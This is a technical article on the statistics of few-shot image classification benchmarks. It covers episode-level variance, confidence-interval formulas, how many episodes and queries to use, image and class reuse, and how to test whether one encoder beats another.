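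### Episodes that are hard for every model

If much of the spread in accuracy comes from the classes and images, an episode that is hard for one encoder should often be hard for another. Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues tested this in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) on 10,000 one-shot episodes from miniImageNet. They measured an episode's difficulty by the model's loss on the queries, which is high when the model gives the correct classes low probabilities.

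One study trained the same small network with four different few-shot methods and ranked the episodes by difficulty for each. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.65 for every pair of methods. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 between the small network and a larger one, ResNet-12. The 50 easiest episodes stayed easy throughout training, and the 50 hardest stayed hard.

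Difficulty is largely a property of the episode, but correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 mean that the relative difficulty of episodes still varies between models. All of these networks were trained on miniImageNet, so they may be more alike than two encoders with different pretraining data. Lafargue and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.675, between the episode accuracies of two combinations of encoder and head on traffic signs. Comparing encoders on identical episodes is useful because they share this much of the difficulty.

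Arnold and colleagues also found that episode difficulty roughly follows a bell curve. They repeatedly checked samples of 50 episodes with a test that should reject about 5% of samples from a true bell curve. It rejected 14% on miniImageNet and 17% on a larger benchmark, so the fit is approximate, but it is good enough for rough statements about single episodes. For example, with a mean accuracy of 45.56% and a standard deviation of 10.7 points, about one CUB200 episode in 20 would score below 28%.

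*Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (2022) argues that methods should be judged by their worst episode, because a user faces one episode rather than the average of 500. In its example, the worst episode has 37.33% accuracy and the best is close to 100%. This is a good argument for products, but worst-episode accuracy is an awkward measure because it falls as the evaluator runs more episodes and is partly the result of bad luck with the queries. The accuracy that 95% of episodes exceed would be a steadier measure, though it also includes query noise.

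### More shots and higher accuracy

More labelled images should reduce σ, because a head fitted on five images per class depends less on any one of them. But extra images also raise the average accuracy, which itself affects σ, so σ doesn't always fall. In SimSiam's scores, it fell from 10.5 to 7.1 points on Plant Disease but rose slightly on the other two datasets.

Two of Lee and colleagues' results on Plant Disease have almost the same accuracy but different numbers of shots. SimSiam's ResNet-50 scored 75.72 ± 0.46 at one shot, and its smaller ResNet-18 scored 75.98 ± 0.40 at five. σ is 10.5 points for the one-shot score and 9.1 for the five-shot one, so the variance is about a quarter lower at five shots. The encoders differ, so this isn't a clean test, but the lower variance is what one would expect if the choice of support images matters less with five shots.

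Accuracy affects σ because episodes have little room to differ when accuracy is near chance or near 100%. If the features barely distinguished the classes, every episode would score about 20%. Better features widen the gap between easy and hard episodes. On one-shot FC100, MoCo v2 scored 31.67% with σ = 7.5, while SimSiam with AugSelf scored 39.37% with σ = 9.1. This wider gap probably offsets the benefit of extra shots on FC100 and CUB200, where five-shot accuracy is still far from 100%.

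Accuracy varies less between episodes when its average is near 100%. If the average is 98%, no episode can beat it by more than two points, so most accuracies fall in a narrow band. Query noise also shrinks, because $m_1(1-m_1)$ approaches zero. Lafargue and colleagues measured an accuracy of 98.30 ± 0.23% for logistic regression on CLIP features of flowers over 600 five-shot episodes, which implies σ = 2.9 points.

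σ can differ between datasets even when accuracy is similar. In the same experiment, CLIP scored 79.59 ± 0.52 on textures and 75.79 ± 0.85 on aircraft, which gives a σ of 6.5 points on textures and 10.6 on aircraft. Some sets of aircraft contain near-identical variants and others don't, so the choice of classes probably affects accuracy more on aircraft than on textures.

For a given dataset and number of shots, σ varies little between encoders of similar accuracy. All six of Lee and colleagues' ResNet-50 encoders have a σ between 10.7 and 11.0 points on one-shot CUB200, although their accuracies range from 42% to 48%. An evaluator can therefore get a good estimate of σ from a published table before running any episodes.

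## How many episodes to run

Lee and colleagues needed 2,000 episodes to get a margin of ±0.47 on SimSiam's one-shot CUB200 score. The margin would have been about ±2.10 with 100 episodes and ±0.21 with 10,000. An evaluator who knows the episode standard deviation σ can calculate the margin before running anything, and can therefore choose the number of episodes instead of copying it from another paper.

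### The formula

Each episode accuracy has variance σ². The evaluator draws the episodes independently, so the variance of their sum is Tσ². Averaging divides the sum by T and therefore its variance by T², which leaves σ²/T, or a standard deviation of σ/√T. The average of many independent numbers closely follows a bell curve even if the numbers themselves don't, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The half-width h of the interval, the number after the ±, is therefore

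$$h = \frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Over many repeated runs, each with new episodes from the same dataset, about 95% of the intervals would contain the mean accuracy over all possible episodes. The formula covers only the noise from sampling episodes from a fixed set of images, so h shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if the dataset has few images.

Solving for T gives the number of episodes for a wanted half-width:

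$$T = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

The tables below apply both versions to two of SimSiam's scores.

| Episodes | CUB200, 1 shot (σ = 10.7) | Plant Disease, 5 shots (σ = 7.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±4.19 | ±2.78 |
| 100 | ±2.10 | ±1.39 |
| 600 | ±0.86 | ±0.57 |
| 1,000 | ±0.66 | ±0.44 |
| 2,000 | ±0.47 | ±0.31 |
| 10,000 | ±0.21 | ±0.14 |

| Wanted half-width | Episodes for CUB200, 1 shot | Episodes for Plant Disease, 5 shots |
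|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 440 | 195 |
| ±0.5 | 1,760 | 775 |
| ±0.25 | 7,040 | 3,100 |
| ±0.1 | 44,000 | 19,400 |

Halving the ± requires four times as many episodes. The number of episodes T is also proportional to σ², so Plant Disease, which has a smaller σ, needs fewer than half as many episodes as CUB200 for the same precision.

With stored features, even the bottom row is practical to run. If fitting and scoring one head takes 20 milliseconds, 44,000 episodes take about 15 minutes. But those episodes would reuse the same 11,780 bird photographs hundreds of times, so an interval of ±0.1 would understate the uncertainty about accuracy on new photographs.

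### What the published counts can resolve

When an evaluator scores two encoders on separate episodes, both scores are noisy, and the half-width of the interval for their difference is √2h, or about 1.4h. A true difference of 1.4h would be significant in only half of all runs. A difference of 2h would be significant in about 80% of runs, a common target in planning experiments. So 2h is a reasonable estimate of the smallest difference that a given number of episodes can reliably detect, although scoring both encoders on the same episodes usually lowers this threshold.

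Ramalho and colleagues averaged 25 episodes per score, which for one-shot CUB200 would be enough to detect differences of about 8 points or more. The smallest detectable difference may be lower, because most of their episodes had ten classes and accuracy probably varied less across them than across five-way episodes. They also compared encoders by each one's highest accuracy among several heads, and with so few episodes, part of that maximum is luck.

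Lafargue and colleagues ran 600 episodes, which they describe as the more common choice in the literature. At this σ, 600 episodes can resolve a difference of about 1.7 points. On one-shot CUB200, the supervised encoder of Lee and colleagues led SimSiam by 1.01 points, and 600 episodes would detect a true lead of that size only a little more than a third of the time. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes, which can resolve about 0.9 points. The combined uncertainty of the two scores is ±0.67, so episode sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lead.

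Some published rankings rest on gaps smaller than the combined uncertainty of the scores. For four-layer networks on five-shot miniImageNet, *Tiny models from tiny data* lists MetaQDA at 72.64 ± 0.62 and MELR at 72.27 ± 0.35. The gap of 0.37 points is about half the combined uncertainty of ±0.71, so the order of the two methods could easily be due to chance.

*RepICL* uses 1,000 episodes for each of 1,218 pairs of encoder and dataset, or about 1.2 million episodes per method. A single pair with σ = 10.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of ±0.66, but the main scores average over many pairs, which reduces the episode noise further.

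In the supplement to a study of how to build training sets for few-shot learning, Sbai and colleagues went up to 10,000 episodes per run, enough to resolve about 0.4 points. They ran everything three times, and their ± measures the variation between runs. A wide ResNet trained on the 64 training classes of miniImageNet scored 61.62 ± 0.17 at one shot. When they picked 64 training classes at random from a much larger pool, the score was 58.49 ± 2.29. Episode noise at T = 10,000 is only about ±0.2, so nearly all of the 2.29 must come from training, most likely from which classes the network saw. A claim about a pretraining method, rather than one trained encoder, therefore needs several training runs, no matter how many episodes each run is evaluated on.

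### Planning a run

An evaluator can set T as follows:

1. Decide on the smallest difference between encoders that would change a decision, and set h to half of it. If a one-point gain would be enough to switch encoders, h is 0.5.
2. Run 100 pilot episodes on the dataset and compute the standard deviation of their accuracies.
3. Put σ and h into the formula for T and add a margin of about 20%.
4. Run that many episodes for every encoder.
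5. Recompute h from the σ of the full run and report that one.

Step 3 includes a margin because the pilot only estimates σ. With 100 episodes, the estimate is typically off by about 7%, which changes T by about 14%. A published ± value for a similar encoder on the same dataset can replace the pilot.

The evaluator should repeat the calculation for each dataset. Ericsson and colleagues report the supervised ResNet-50 at 68.90 ± 0.87 on aircraft models and 98.51 ± 0.16 on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. If they ran the same number of episodes on both, the aircraft score would need about 30 times as many episodes to be as precise as the Caltech101 score.

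The Caltech101 score is less precise than the aircraft score relative to its error rate. The encoder gets 1.49% of Caltech101 queries wrong, so ±0.16 points is 11% of its errors, while ±0.87 points is only 3% of its errors on aircraft. A 0.3-point gain would be trivial on aircraft but would remove a fifth of the errors on Caltech101. When accuracy is near 100%, it therefore makes sense to choose the half-width h as a share of the error rate.

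### Few episodes, or accuracies near 100%

The 1.96 in the formula applies when σ is known. With few episodes, the estimate of σ is unreliable, and the intervals are too narrow on average. If episode accuracies are normally distributed, an interval of ±1.96σ/√T, with σ estimated from the episodes, contains the true mean 88% of the time with five episodes and 92% of the time with ten, instead of 95%.

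Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78 for five episodes, 2.26 for ten, 2.06 for 25 and 2.00 for 60. The 25-episode interval on CUB200 widens from ±4.19 to ±4.42. By 600 episodes, the correction is negligible.

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for few-shot tasks on text, used simulation to check how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. It took more than 60 episodes for that rate to come within one percentage point of 95%, however many test items each episode had. Two of the six earlier language evaluations it compared used a single episode, which gives no estimate of σ. Two others used five, one used ten and one used 1,000.

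Accuracies near 100% cause a different problem because their distribution is skewed. Most episodes score at or close to 100%, while a few hard ones score far lower. Lafargue and colleagues evaluated CLIP features of flowers on episodes that shared no images, and the dataset could supply at most 14 of these. They used Student's t and still reported 99.39 ± 0.84, which puts the upper end of the interval at an impossible 100.23%.

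The bootstrap handles skewed accuracies better. The evaluator draws T values at random, with replacement, from the T measured episode accuracies and averages them. After doing this 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. The evaluator doesn't have to fit new heads, and the interval can extend further on one side of the mean than on the other but can't go above 100%.

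The bootstrap doesn't fix the problem of too few episodes. With five episodes, its intervals are about a tenth narrower than even those from the 1.96 formula. It also can't account for hard episodes that weren't sampled. If one episode in ten contains an error, about 4% of 30-episode runs will be perfect, and both the formula and the bootstrap will then give 100 ± 0. An evaluator with few episodes and high accuracies can fix this by running more episodes or choosing a harder dataset.

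### Stopping when the result looks significant

Stopping as soon as one encoder is significantly ahead, instead of planning the number of episodes in advance, makes a false positive more likely. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone checks it, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of checks. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good encoders after every 100 episodes up to 2,000. The probability that at least one of the 20 comparisons shows a significant difference is about 25%.

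Early stopping also exaggerates the difference. After 100 separate episodes per encoder with σ = 10.7, only a gap of 3 points or more is significant. Anyone who stops there because the gap is significant will report a lead of at least 3 points, even if the true lead is half a point or zero.

Stopping once h is small enough is much safer, because the decision depends on the spread of the accuracies and not on which encoder is ahead. For the same reason, the pilot episodes can count towards the final T if the evaluator used them only to estimate σ. If the evaluator also used them to choose the penalty or the head, the final run needs new episodes. Stopping on h can still bias the average slightly near 100% accuracy, where a lucky run of easy episodes raises the average and lowers σ at the same time.

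### More episodes or more queries?

An evaluator can also narrow the interval by scoring more queries in each episode, which reduces the query noise but not α, the variance from the classes and support images. The number of episodes becomes

$$T = \left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2 \left(\alpha + \frac{m_1 - m_2}{NQ}\right)$$

For SimSiam on one-shot FC100, using all 599 remaining images per class as queries instead of 15 could cut the number of episodes needed for ±0.25 from about 4,130 to 2,290. CUB200 has only about 58 images left per class, and using them all would cut the number needed for ±0.5 from 1,760 to 1,380 at best.

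This tradeoff matters most when each episode takes a long time to run. *Tiny models from tiny data* tests a method that generates 20,000 synthetic training images per episode, and each episode takes 6.41 hours on one graphics card, including training. The usual 600 episodes would take 160 days, so the researchers ran 120 and used every remaining image as a query. They chose 120 to match the precision of the results for LabelHalluc, an earlier method tested on 600 episodes.

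Extra queries account for less than half of the reduction in episodes. For LabelHalluc, using all the queries would reduce the number of episodes only from 600 to about 380. The rest comes from the new method's smaller spread in accuracy between episodes, which was 2.8 points in a preliminary test, compared with about 5 for LabelHalluc. The plan worked for the network it was designed for, which got ±0.50 on miniImageNet, compared with ±0.48 for LabelHalluc. A smaller network, whose accuracy varied more, got ±1.14.

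Bragg and colleagues looked for the best way to split a fixed computing budget between more episodes and more test items per episode. Their model took about 97 seconds to train on each episode and about a tenth of a second to classify each test item. They simulated 1,000 runs for every combination of budget, number of episodes and test items per episode, with true accuracies from 30% to 95%. The smallest budget whose best split allowed more than 60 episodes was 36 hours on one graphics card. Going to 48 hours made the confidence interval 13% narrower, and the next three increases narrowed it by only 9%, 7% and 5%. They chose 48 hours, enough for 90 episodes per dataset with about 470 test items each.

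A standard result for this kind of sampling gives a similar answer. If fitting one episode costs $c_e$ and classifying one query costs $c_q$, the narrowest interval for a given budget comes from

$$NQ = \sqrt{\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_e}{c_q}}$$

With the simulations' assumed accuracy of 75% and spread of 5 points between episodes, this gives roughly 270 test items. The optimum is flat, so using 470 items widens the interval by only a few per cent. The assumed spread is the weaker part of the design, because in their few-shot tests without extra training, accuracy varied by more than 5 points between episodes on 11 of 12 datasets, and the intervals from 90 episodes ranged from ±0.7 to ±2.2. With a spread of 8 points, the best number of test items falls to about 170, and more of the budget should go to episodes.

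The 90 episodes suit a model that needs more than a minute and a half of training per episode. They would be a poor choice for a logistic-regression head, since one-shot CUB200 would have a ± of 2.2. If fitting the head takes 10,000 times as long as classifying one stored vector, the same formula gives about 550 queries per episode on CUB200, but five species have only about 290 images left to use as queries. With frozen features and a fixed dataset, the evaluator can therefore classify every remaining image of the five classes and run as many episodes as h requires.

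## Why more episodes cannot make up for a small dataset

The half-width 1.96σ/√T does not account for the number of images in the dataset. An evaluator with stored features could run 100,000 five-shot episodes on FC100's test split in about half an hour and get ±0.05, but all of those episodes would be drawn from the same 12,000 photographs of 20 classes.

The table shows how often 2,000 five-way, five-shot episodes of 100 images each reuse the images of each dataset. The last row gives the ± if no two episodes could share an image, calculated with σ from SimSiam's published five-shot scores.

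| | FC100 | CUB200 | Plant Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 12,000 | 11,780 | 54,305 |
| Average uses of each image in 2,000 episodes | 17 | 17 | 4 |
| Most episodes that can share no image | 120 | 117 | 543 |
| Published ±, 2,000 episodes | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| ± without any reuse | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

CUB200 can't reach 117 episodes. For example, a species with 59 photographs fills two sets of 20 and has 19 left over, one too few for a third. If every species filled only two sets, there would be 80 episodes and the ± would be 2.4.

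On Plant Disease, each image is used four times on average, but the number varies widely between classes. The usual sampler picks every class equally often, so in 2,000 episodes it makes about 5,260 draws from each. It uses each of the 152 images of healthy potato leaves about 35 times, and each image in the largest class about once.

### Closed and open intervals

Suppose a pollster questions 100 voters, then repeatedly picks 20 of them at random and averages their answers. After thousands of rounds, the pollster knows the average opinion of the 100 almost exactly, but knows no more about other voters than after the original 100 interviews.

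Lafargue and colleagues call the usual few-shot interval closed because it gives the likely range of results if someone repeated the experiment on the same data. An open interval gives the likely range on new data from the same source, which for CUB200 would mean new photographs of the same bird species.

The gap between the two has a simple formula, which comes from work on another method that reuses data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted on a random part of one dataset, and the parts overlap just as episodes do. Xu, Zhu and Shao (2022), in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics*, give the variance of such an average. Applied to episodes, it is

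$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = V_D + \frac{\sigma^2 - V_D}{T}$$

Here σ² is the variance of a single episode's accuracy. $V_D$ is the variance that would remain after running every possible episode, because a newly collected dataset would have a slightly different average accuracy. The closed interval measures the second term but not $V_D$.

For five-shot FC100, σ² is about 75 squared points. If $V_D$ were 0.4, the two intervals would develop like this as the evaluator adds episodes:

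| Episodes | Closed ± | ± including $V_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.69 | 2.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 1.24 |

The first 2,000 episodes are worth running, but the next 98,000 barely improve the estimate for new images. With 100 episodes, the closed interval is only a fifth too narrow, because most of the uncertainty still comes from sampling episodes.

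The value 0.4 is an assumption, but $V_D$ has an upper limit. In *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) study the same problem for repeated splits of a dataset into training and test parts. They note that the average over all possible splits has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. For FC100, the average of 120 episodes without shared images is an unbiased estimate with variance 75/120, or about 0.63, so $V_D$ can't be larger than that.

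Images can be reused across episodes. A mean over 2,000 overlapping episodes is a better estimate of accuracy on new photographs than a mean over 120 episodes that share no images. The mistake is to read the ± beside that mean as if it included the variation from one set of photographs to another.

That reading is still common. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026) averages 100 randomly sampled episodes and presents the interval as a measure of each result's "statistical reliability". It uses Student's t distribution, which doesn't account for episodes reusing the same images. Luo and colleagues recommend sampling more tasks until the interval is small enough. That is good advice for reducing episode noise, which was their concern, but on a small dataset it can't make the result more certain for new images.

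### Sampling without reuse

Lafargue and colleagues computed open intervals with the sampler that discards each image after use. Sampling stops when too few unused images remain for another episode, so the dataset determines the number of episodes, T. Because T can be small, they used Student's t-distribution for the intervals.

They ran this with CLIP, DINO and several heads on nine datasets, using 5-way 5-shot episodes with 15 queries per class, and compared the results with those from 600 ordinary episodes. The scores here are for logistic regression on CLIP's features on eight of the nine datasets. The image counts are for each dataset's test split, so "CUB" here has only about 30 species.

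| Dataset | Images | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| CUB | 1,770 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| MSCOCO | 151,545 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 |
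| Quickdraw | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On textures, the open interval is almost nine times as wide as the closed one. The paper's four no-reuse scores on this dataset are all whole multiples of 1/525, which suggests that they come from only seven episodes of 75 queries each.

On Quickdraw, the open interval is narrower than the closed one. The dataset is so large that 600 random episodes hardly ever reuse an image, and the run without reuse had more episodes (about 2,000, judging by the widths). Lafargue and colleagues accept that closed intervals may be a fair approximation on datasets of this size.

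Across the 36 pairs of intervals in the paper's results, the open interval is on average 4.0 times as wide as the closed one. This matches the abstract and conclusion, which both describe the usual method as understating the uncertainty, but the sentence in the text that gives closed intervals as 3.8 times larger on average has the two reversed. Neither average is much use to an evaluator, because the ratio of open to closed width runs from 0.5 on Quickdraw to 11 on textures. The ratio also depends on the number of episodes, T. With 2,000 ordinary episodes instead of 600, every closed interval would be 1.8 times narrower and the open ones would not change.

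Of the 135 comparisons between methods, 114 were significant with closed intervals and 57 with open intervals. Scoring both methods on the same episodes restores significance to many of the comparisons that lost it. On textures, CLIP and DINO, each with logistic regression and with fine-tuning, scored from 76.87% to 83.29%. The closed intervals put these four results in a clear order, but the open intervals all overlap.

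### The average moves too

An open interval should be wider than a closed one but have roughly the same centre. On traffic signs, the open interval's centre is six points lower, which puts the ordinary score far outside the interval. The ordinary scores on MSCOCO and Fungi also fall outside their open intervals by more than chance would explain. The Aircraft score falls just outside, but with only about 14 episodes that could be chance.

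The likely cause is that small classes run out first when images are not reused, so the two samplers estimate different quantities. In Plant Disease, the usual sampler includes healthy potato leaves in 13% of episodes, however many episodes it runs. Without reuse, the class's 152 images are enough for seven episodes at 20 images each, so the class runs out after about 53 episodes in total. If the large classes that remain are hard to tell apart, the score falls. That would fit the traffic signs, where several of the most photographed signs are speed limits that differ only in the number.

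Datasets with classes of equal size mostly avoid the problem. Omniglot has exactly 20 drawings of each character, so each character fills one set, and the dataset's average moves by only half a point.

It is better to keep the average from the usual sampler, which treats all classes equally and is more precise, and to use the no-reuse episodes only to find the width of the interval. An evaluator could instead cut every class down to the size of the smallest, so that they all run out together, but for Plant Disease that would leave about 53 episodes and a ± of about 2 instead of 0.6.

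### An interval that keeps the overlapping episodes

A single pass through the dataset wastes most of its information. Fuchs and colleagues make this point about comparing two learning algorithms on separate pieces of data, where the correct test would be "severely underpowered". Like Xu and colleagues, they instead construct intervals for averages of overlapping samples.

The version in the random-forest paper suits few-shot evaluation because it is built from no-reuse passes. The evaluator runs the no-reuse sampler many times, each time shuffling the dataset again, and averages all the episodes. Episodes within a pass share no images, but those from different passes do. Write M′ for the number of episodes in a pass, $s^2$ for the variance between episodes within a pass, and $b^2$ for the variance between the averages of the passes. The estimate of Xu and colleagues can then be rearranged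 as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar A) = \frac{s^2}{M'} - b^2$$

The left part is the full uncertainty of one pass. All passes use the same images, so $b^2$ is the part of that uncertainty caused by the random assignment of images to episodes. Averaging many passes removes this part, and the uncertainty that remains comes from the data.

For five-shot FC100, $s^2/M'$ is 75/120, or 0.63. If the averages of the passes had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, $b^2$ would be 0.25 and the remaining variance 0.38, which gives an interval of ±1.2 points. That is narrower than the ±1.6 from a single pass but three times as wide as the published ±0.38. About 200 passes would be enough to estimate $b^2$ to within 10%. This means fitting 24,000 heads, which takes eight minutes at 20 milliseconds each.

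The theory assumes that each sample is drawn evenly from one pool, but an episode picks classes first and then images. A pass through a balanced dataset also uses every class almost equally often, so its average varies less than $s^2/M'$ implies, and the resulting interval is probably too wide. The variance estimate can also be negative when the true variance is small, in which case the evaluator can use the single-pass interval as an upper limit.

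Both kinds of open interval also assume that images are independent, but the leaf photographs are not. If each leaf appears in four pictures, the number of independent images in Plant Disease is closer to 13,600 than to 54,305, and its open interval could be up to twice as wide, or ±1.2. The evaluator can account for this by removing all photographs of a leaf together.

*Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) has the same problem with images made from vibrations in optical fibres. It repeats each evaluation with 20 support sets on a fixed test set of 720 images. The small test set adds more uncertainty than the choice of support set, so drawing more support sets would not have helped much. Because images from one recording session may resemble each other, the paper treats its intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

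### The best number of queries when nothing is reused

When episodes can share images, an evaluator may as well score every image left over after choosing the support set. Without reuse, each query takes an image that another episode could have used, so fifteen queries per class is usually too many.

A balanced dataset of C classes with M images each supplies about CM / (N(K + Q)) episodes. Dividing the variance of one episode, α + (m₁ − m₂)/(NQ), by that number gives

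$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) \approx \frac{N}{CM}\left(\alpha Q + \frac{K(m_1-m_2)}{NQ} + \alpha K + \frac{m_1-m_2}{N}\right)$$

Only the first two terms in the bracket depend on Q. One grows with Q because longer episodes leave fewer of them, and the other shrinks because more queries make each episode less noisy. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$Q^* = \sqrt{\frac{K\,(m_1-m_2)}{N\,\alpha}}$$

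Suppose 5-way 5-shot episodes have a mean accuracy $m_1$ of 0.80, $m_2$ of 0.68 and α of 0.006. This α means that accuracy would still vary by about 8 points between episodes with unlimited queries. Then Q* = √(0.12/0.006) = √20, or about 4.5, so the evaluator should use four or five queries per class.

Lafargue and colleagues also searched for the best value experimentally, using CLIP on real image datasets. The table lists their values beside the formula's, which use the same three inputs for every number of shots.

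| Shots | Formula | Found by experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7 |

The small differences are in the expected direction. With one shot, accuracy depends more on which support images are drawn, so α is larger than 0.006 and the best Q is lower. With ten shots, accuracy depends less on the draw, so α is smaller than 0.006 and the best Q is higher.

The number of images, CM, doesn't appear in Q*, so the best number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Lafargue and colleagues also found this on real datasets, and got similar values with DINOv2 as the encoder.

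In simulations with two classes, they found that a single huge episode gave the narrowest interval above about 20 shots. That result probably won't carry over to CUB200, because their simulated episodes always contained both classes. Only the images varied, and α fell towards zero as the number of shots K grew. When each episode draws five species out of 200, the choice of species keeps α well above zero at any number of shots.

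They describe α and the other quantities as hard to estimate, but with stored features it isn't hard. The evaluator fits a few hundred heads, scores each on all the remaining images of its classes, and records the accuracy for every class. The mean of these accuracies is $m_1$, the mean of their squares is $m_2$, and the variance of the episode averages is roughly α.

Using fewer queries per class gives a modest but worthwhile gain. With the inputs above, going from 15 queries to 5 on a dataset the size of FC100 doubles the number of separate episodes from 120 to 240 and narrows the interval from ±1.6 to ±1.3. The gain is larger at one shot, because an episode with 15 queries per class uses 15 images for testing for every one it uses for fitting.

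### The number of classes sets another limit

Sampling FC100 without reusing images gives at most 120 episodes. Those 120 episodes have 600 class places but only 20 classes to fill them, so each class appears in 30 episodes. If the encoder handles otters badly, accuracy falls in all 30 episodes that include them. Lafargue and colleagues argue that sampling without reuse lets one treat both classes and images as fresh draws from a wider population. That is reasonable for images, but it holds for classes only if each one appears once, as in their Omniglot run.

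FC100 has enough classes for only four episodes that share no class, Plant Disease for seven and CUB200 for forty. More photographs of the same classes wouldn't change these numbers. For estimating how an encoder does on classes outside the dataset, the sample size is the number of classes, which is 20, 38 or 200.

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of test classes matters. They set aside 120 ImageNet classes not used in training and found two few-shot methods, a prototypical network and one with a ridge-regression head, whose accuracies over all 120 differed by 0.5 points. They then drew 20 of the 120 classes at random 100 times, as if each draw were the benchmark's test classes, and compared the methods on 20,000 episodes each. In 15% of the draws the worse method came out ahead, and in 25% the lead was more than twice its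 true size.

Episode noise can't explain those reversals, because it is very small after 20,000 episodes. A single method's accuracy on the 20 classes had a standard deviation of 2.49 points between draws, so a 95% range extends about 5 points either side. The closed interval for the same score would be a few tenths of a point at most.

Using more test classes prevented most wrong orderings. In an experiment with a pool of 552 classes and a true difference of 0.5 points, 20 test classes gave the wrong order in 20% of draws, and 160 test classes gave it in none. A wrong order is also less likely when the true difference is larger. In a similar experiment with a true difference of 1 point, 20 test classes gave the wrong order in 10% of draws.

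Setlur and colleagues tested networks trained on episodes, not frozen encoders with a logistic-regression head, so their percentages may not carry over exactly. The spread between sets of classes probably does carry over, since it depends largely on how hard the classes are. The problem may well be worse for FC100 than for their random draws, because FC100's 20 test classes come from only four superclasses.

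### Resampling by class

A confidence interval for results on new classes has to treat the class as the sampling unit. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents in beach videos, applies the same principle to its test set. Frames from one video look alike, and models tend to succeed or fail on whole videos, so its bootstrap resamples the 71 videos rather than the thousands of frames.

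A bootstrap over classes is awkward for episodes, because a class that comes up twice in the resample can't fill two places in the same episode. Leaving out one class at a time is easier and needs no new heads. For each class c, the evaluator takes the saved episodes that don't contain it and averages their accuracies to get $\bar A_{(-c)}$. With $\bar A_{(\cdot)}$ for the mean of these C averages, the standard error for new classes is

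$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\bar A_{(-c)} - \bar A_{(\cdot)}\right)^2}$$

This is the jackknife, a method related to the bootstrap. If leaving out a class typically shifts the FC100 average by half a point, the standard error is √(0.95 × 20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points. The Student's t multiplier for 20 classes is 2.09, so the interval is ±4.6 points, close to what Setlur and colleagues found by drawing new classes. The calculation also includes some noise from sampling episodes, which stays small with 10,000 episodes or more.

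Applied to five-shot FC100, where SimSiam scored 50.36%, the three intervals are:

| The claim | What has to vary | How to get the interval | ± for SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on episodes from these 12,000 images | Episodes | 1.96σ/√T | 0.38 |
| Accuracy on new photographs of the same 20 classes | Images | Repeated no-reuse passes, with a single pass as the upper limit | At most about 1.6 |
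| Accuracy on other classes of the same kind | Classes | Leave out one class at a time | Roughly 5, judging by the ImageNet experiment |

"Of the same kind" means from the four superclasses in FC100's test part. For vehicles or flowers the evaluator needs another dataset.

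## Testing whether one encoder beats another

A choice between two encoders depends on the difference between their scores, and that difference has an interval of its own. Readers often skip it and check whether the two published intervals overlap. Two results from Lee and colleagues show why that is a poor test. Both compare MoCo v2 with and without AugSelf on CUB200:

| Setting | MoCo v2 | MoCo v2 with AugSelf | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
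|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 5 shots | 56.92 ± 0.47 | 57.35 ± 0.48 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| ResNet-18, 1 shot | 37.62 ± 0.42 | 38.33 ± 0.41 | 0.71 | 2.4 |

The last column is the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard error. The standard error of each score is its ± value divided by 1.96. If the two encoders saw separate episodes, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard errors. In the first row that is √(0.240² + 0.245²), or 0.34 points, so the gap of 0.43 points is 1.25 standard errors.

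The intervals overlap in both rows, but the second gain probably isn't noise, while the first easily could be. Two equally good encoders would produce a gap of at least 1.25 standard errors in about one comparison in five, and a gap of at least 2.4 in fewer than one in fifty.

Lee and colleagues write that AugSelf improves SimSiam and MoCo "in all cases with a large margin". In 22 of the 24 cases, the gain is between 1.2 and 6.3 points, far larger than the noise. The claim fails for the other two cases, which are shown in the table.

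Requiring two encoders' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether one is better. If both intervals have half-width h, they separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 2h, which is 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Equally good encoders produce a gap that large about 0.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The stricter threshold misses more real differences: when the true gap is 2h, a direct test of the difference detects it in about 80% of runs, and the overlap rule in only half.

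### Scoring both encoders on the same episodes

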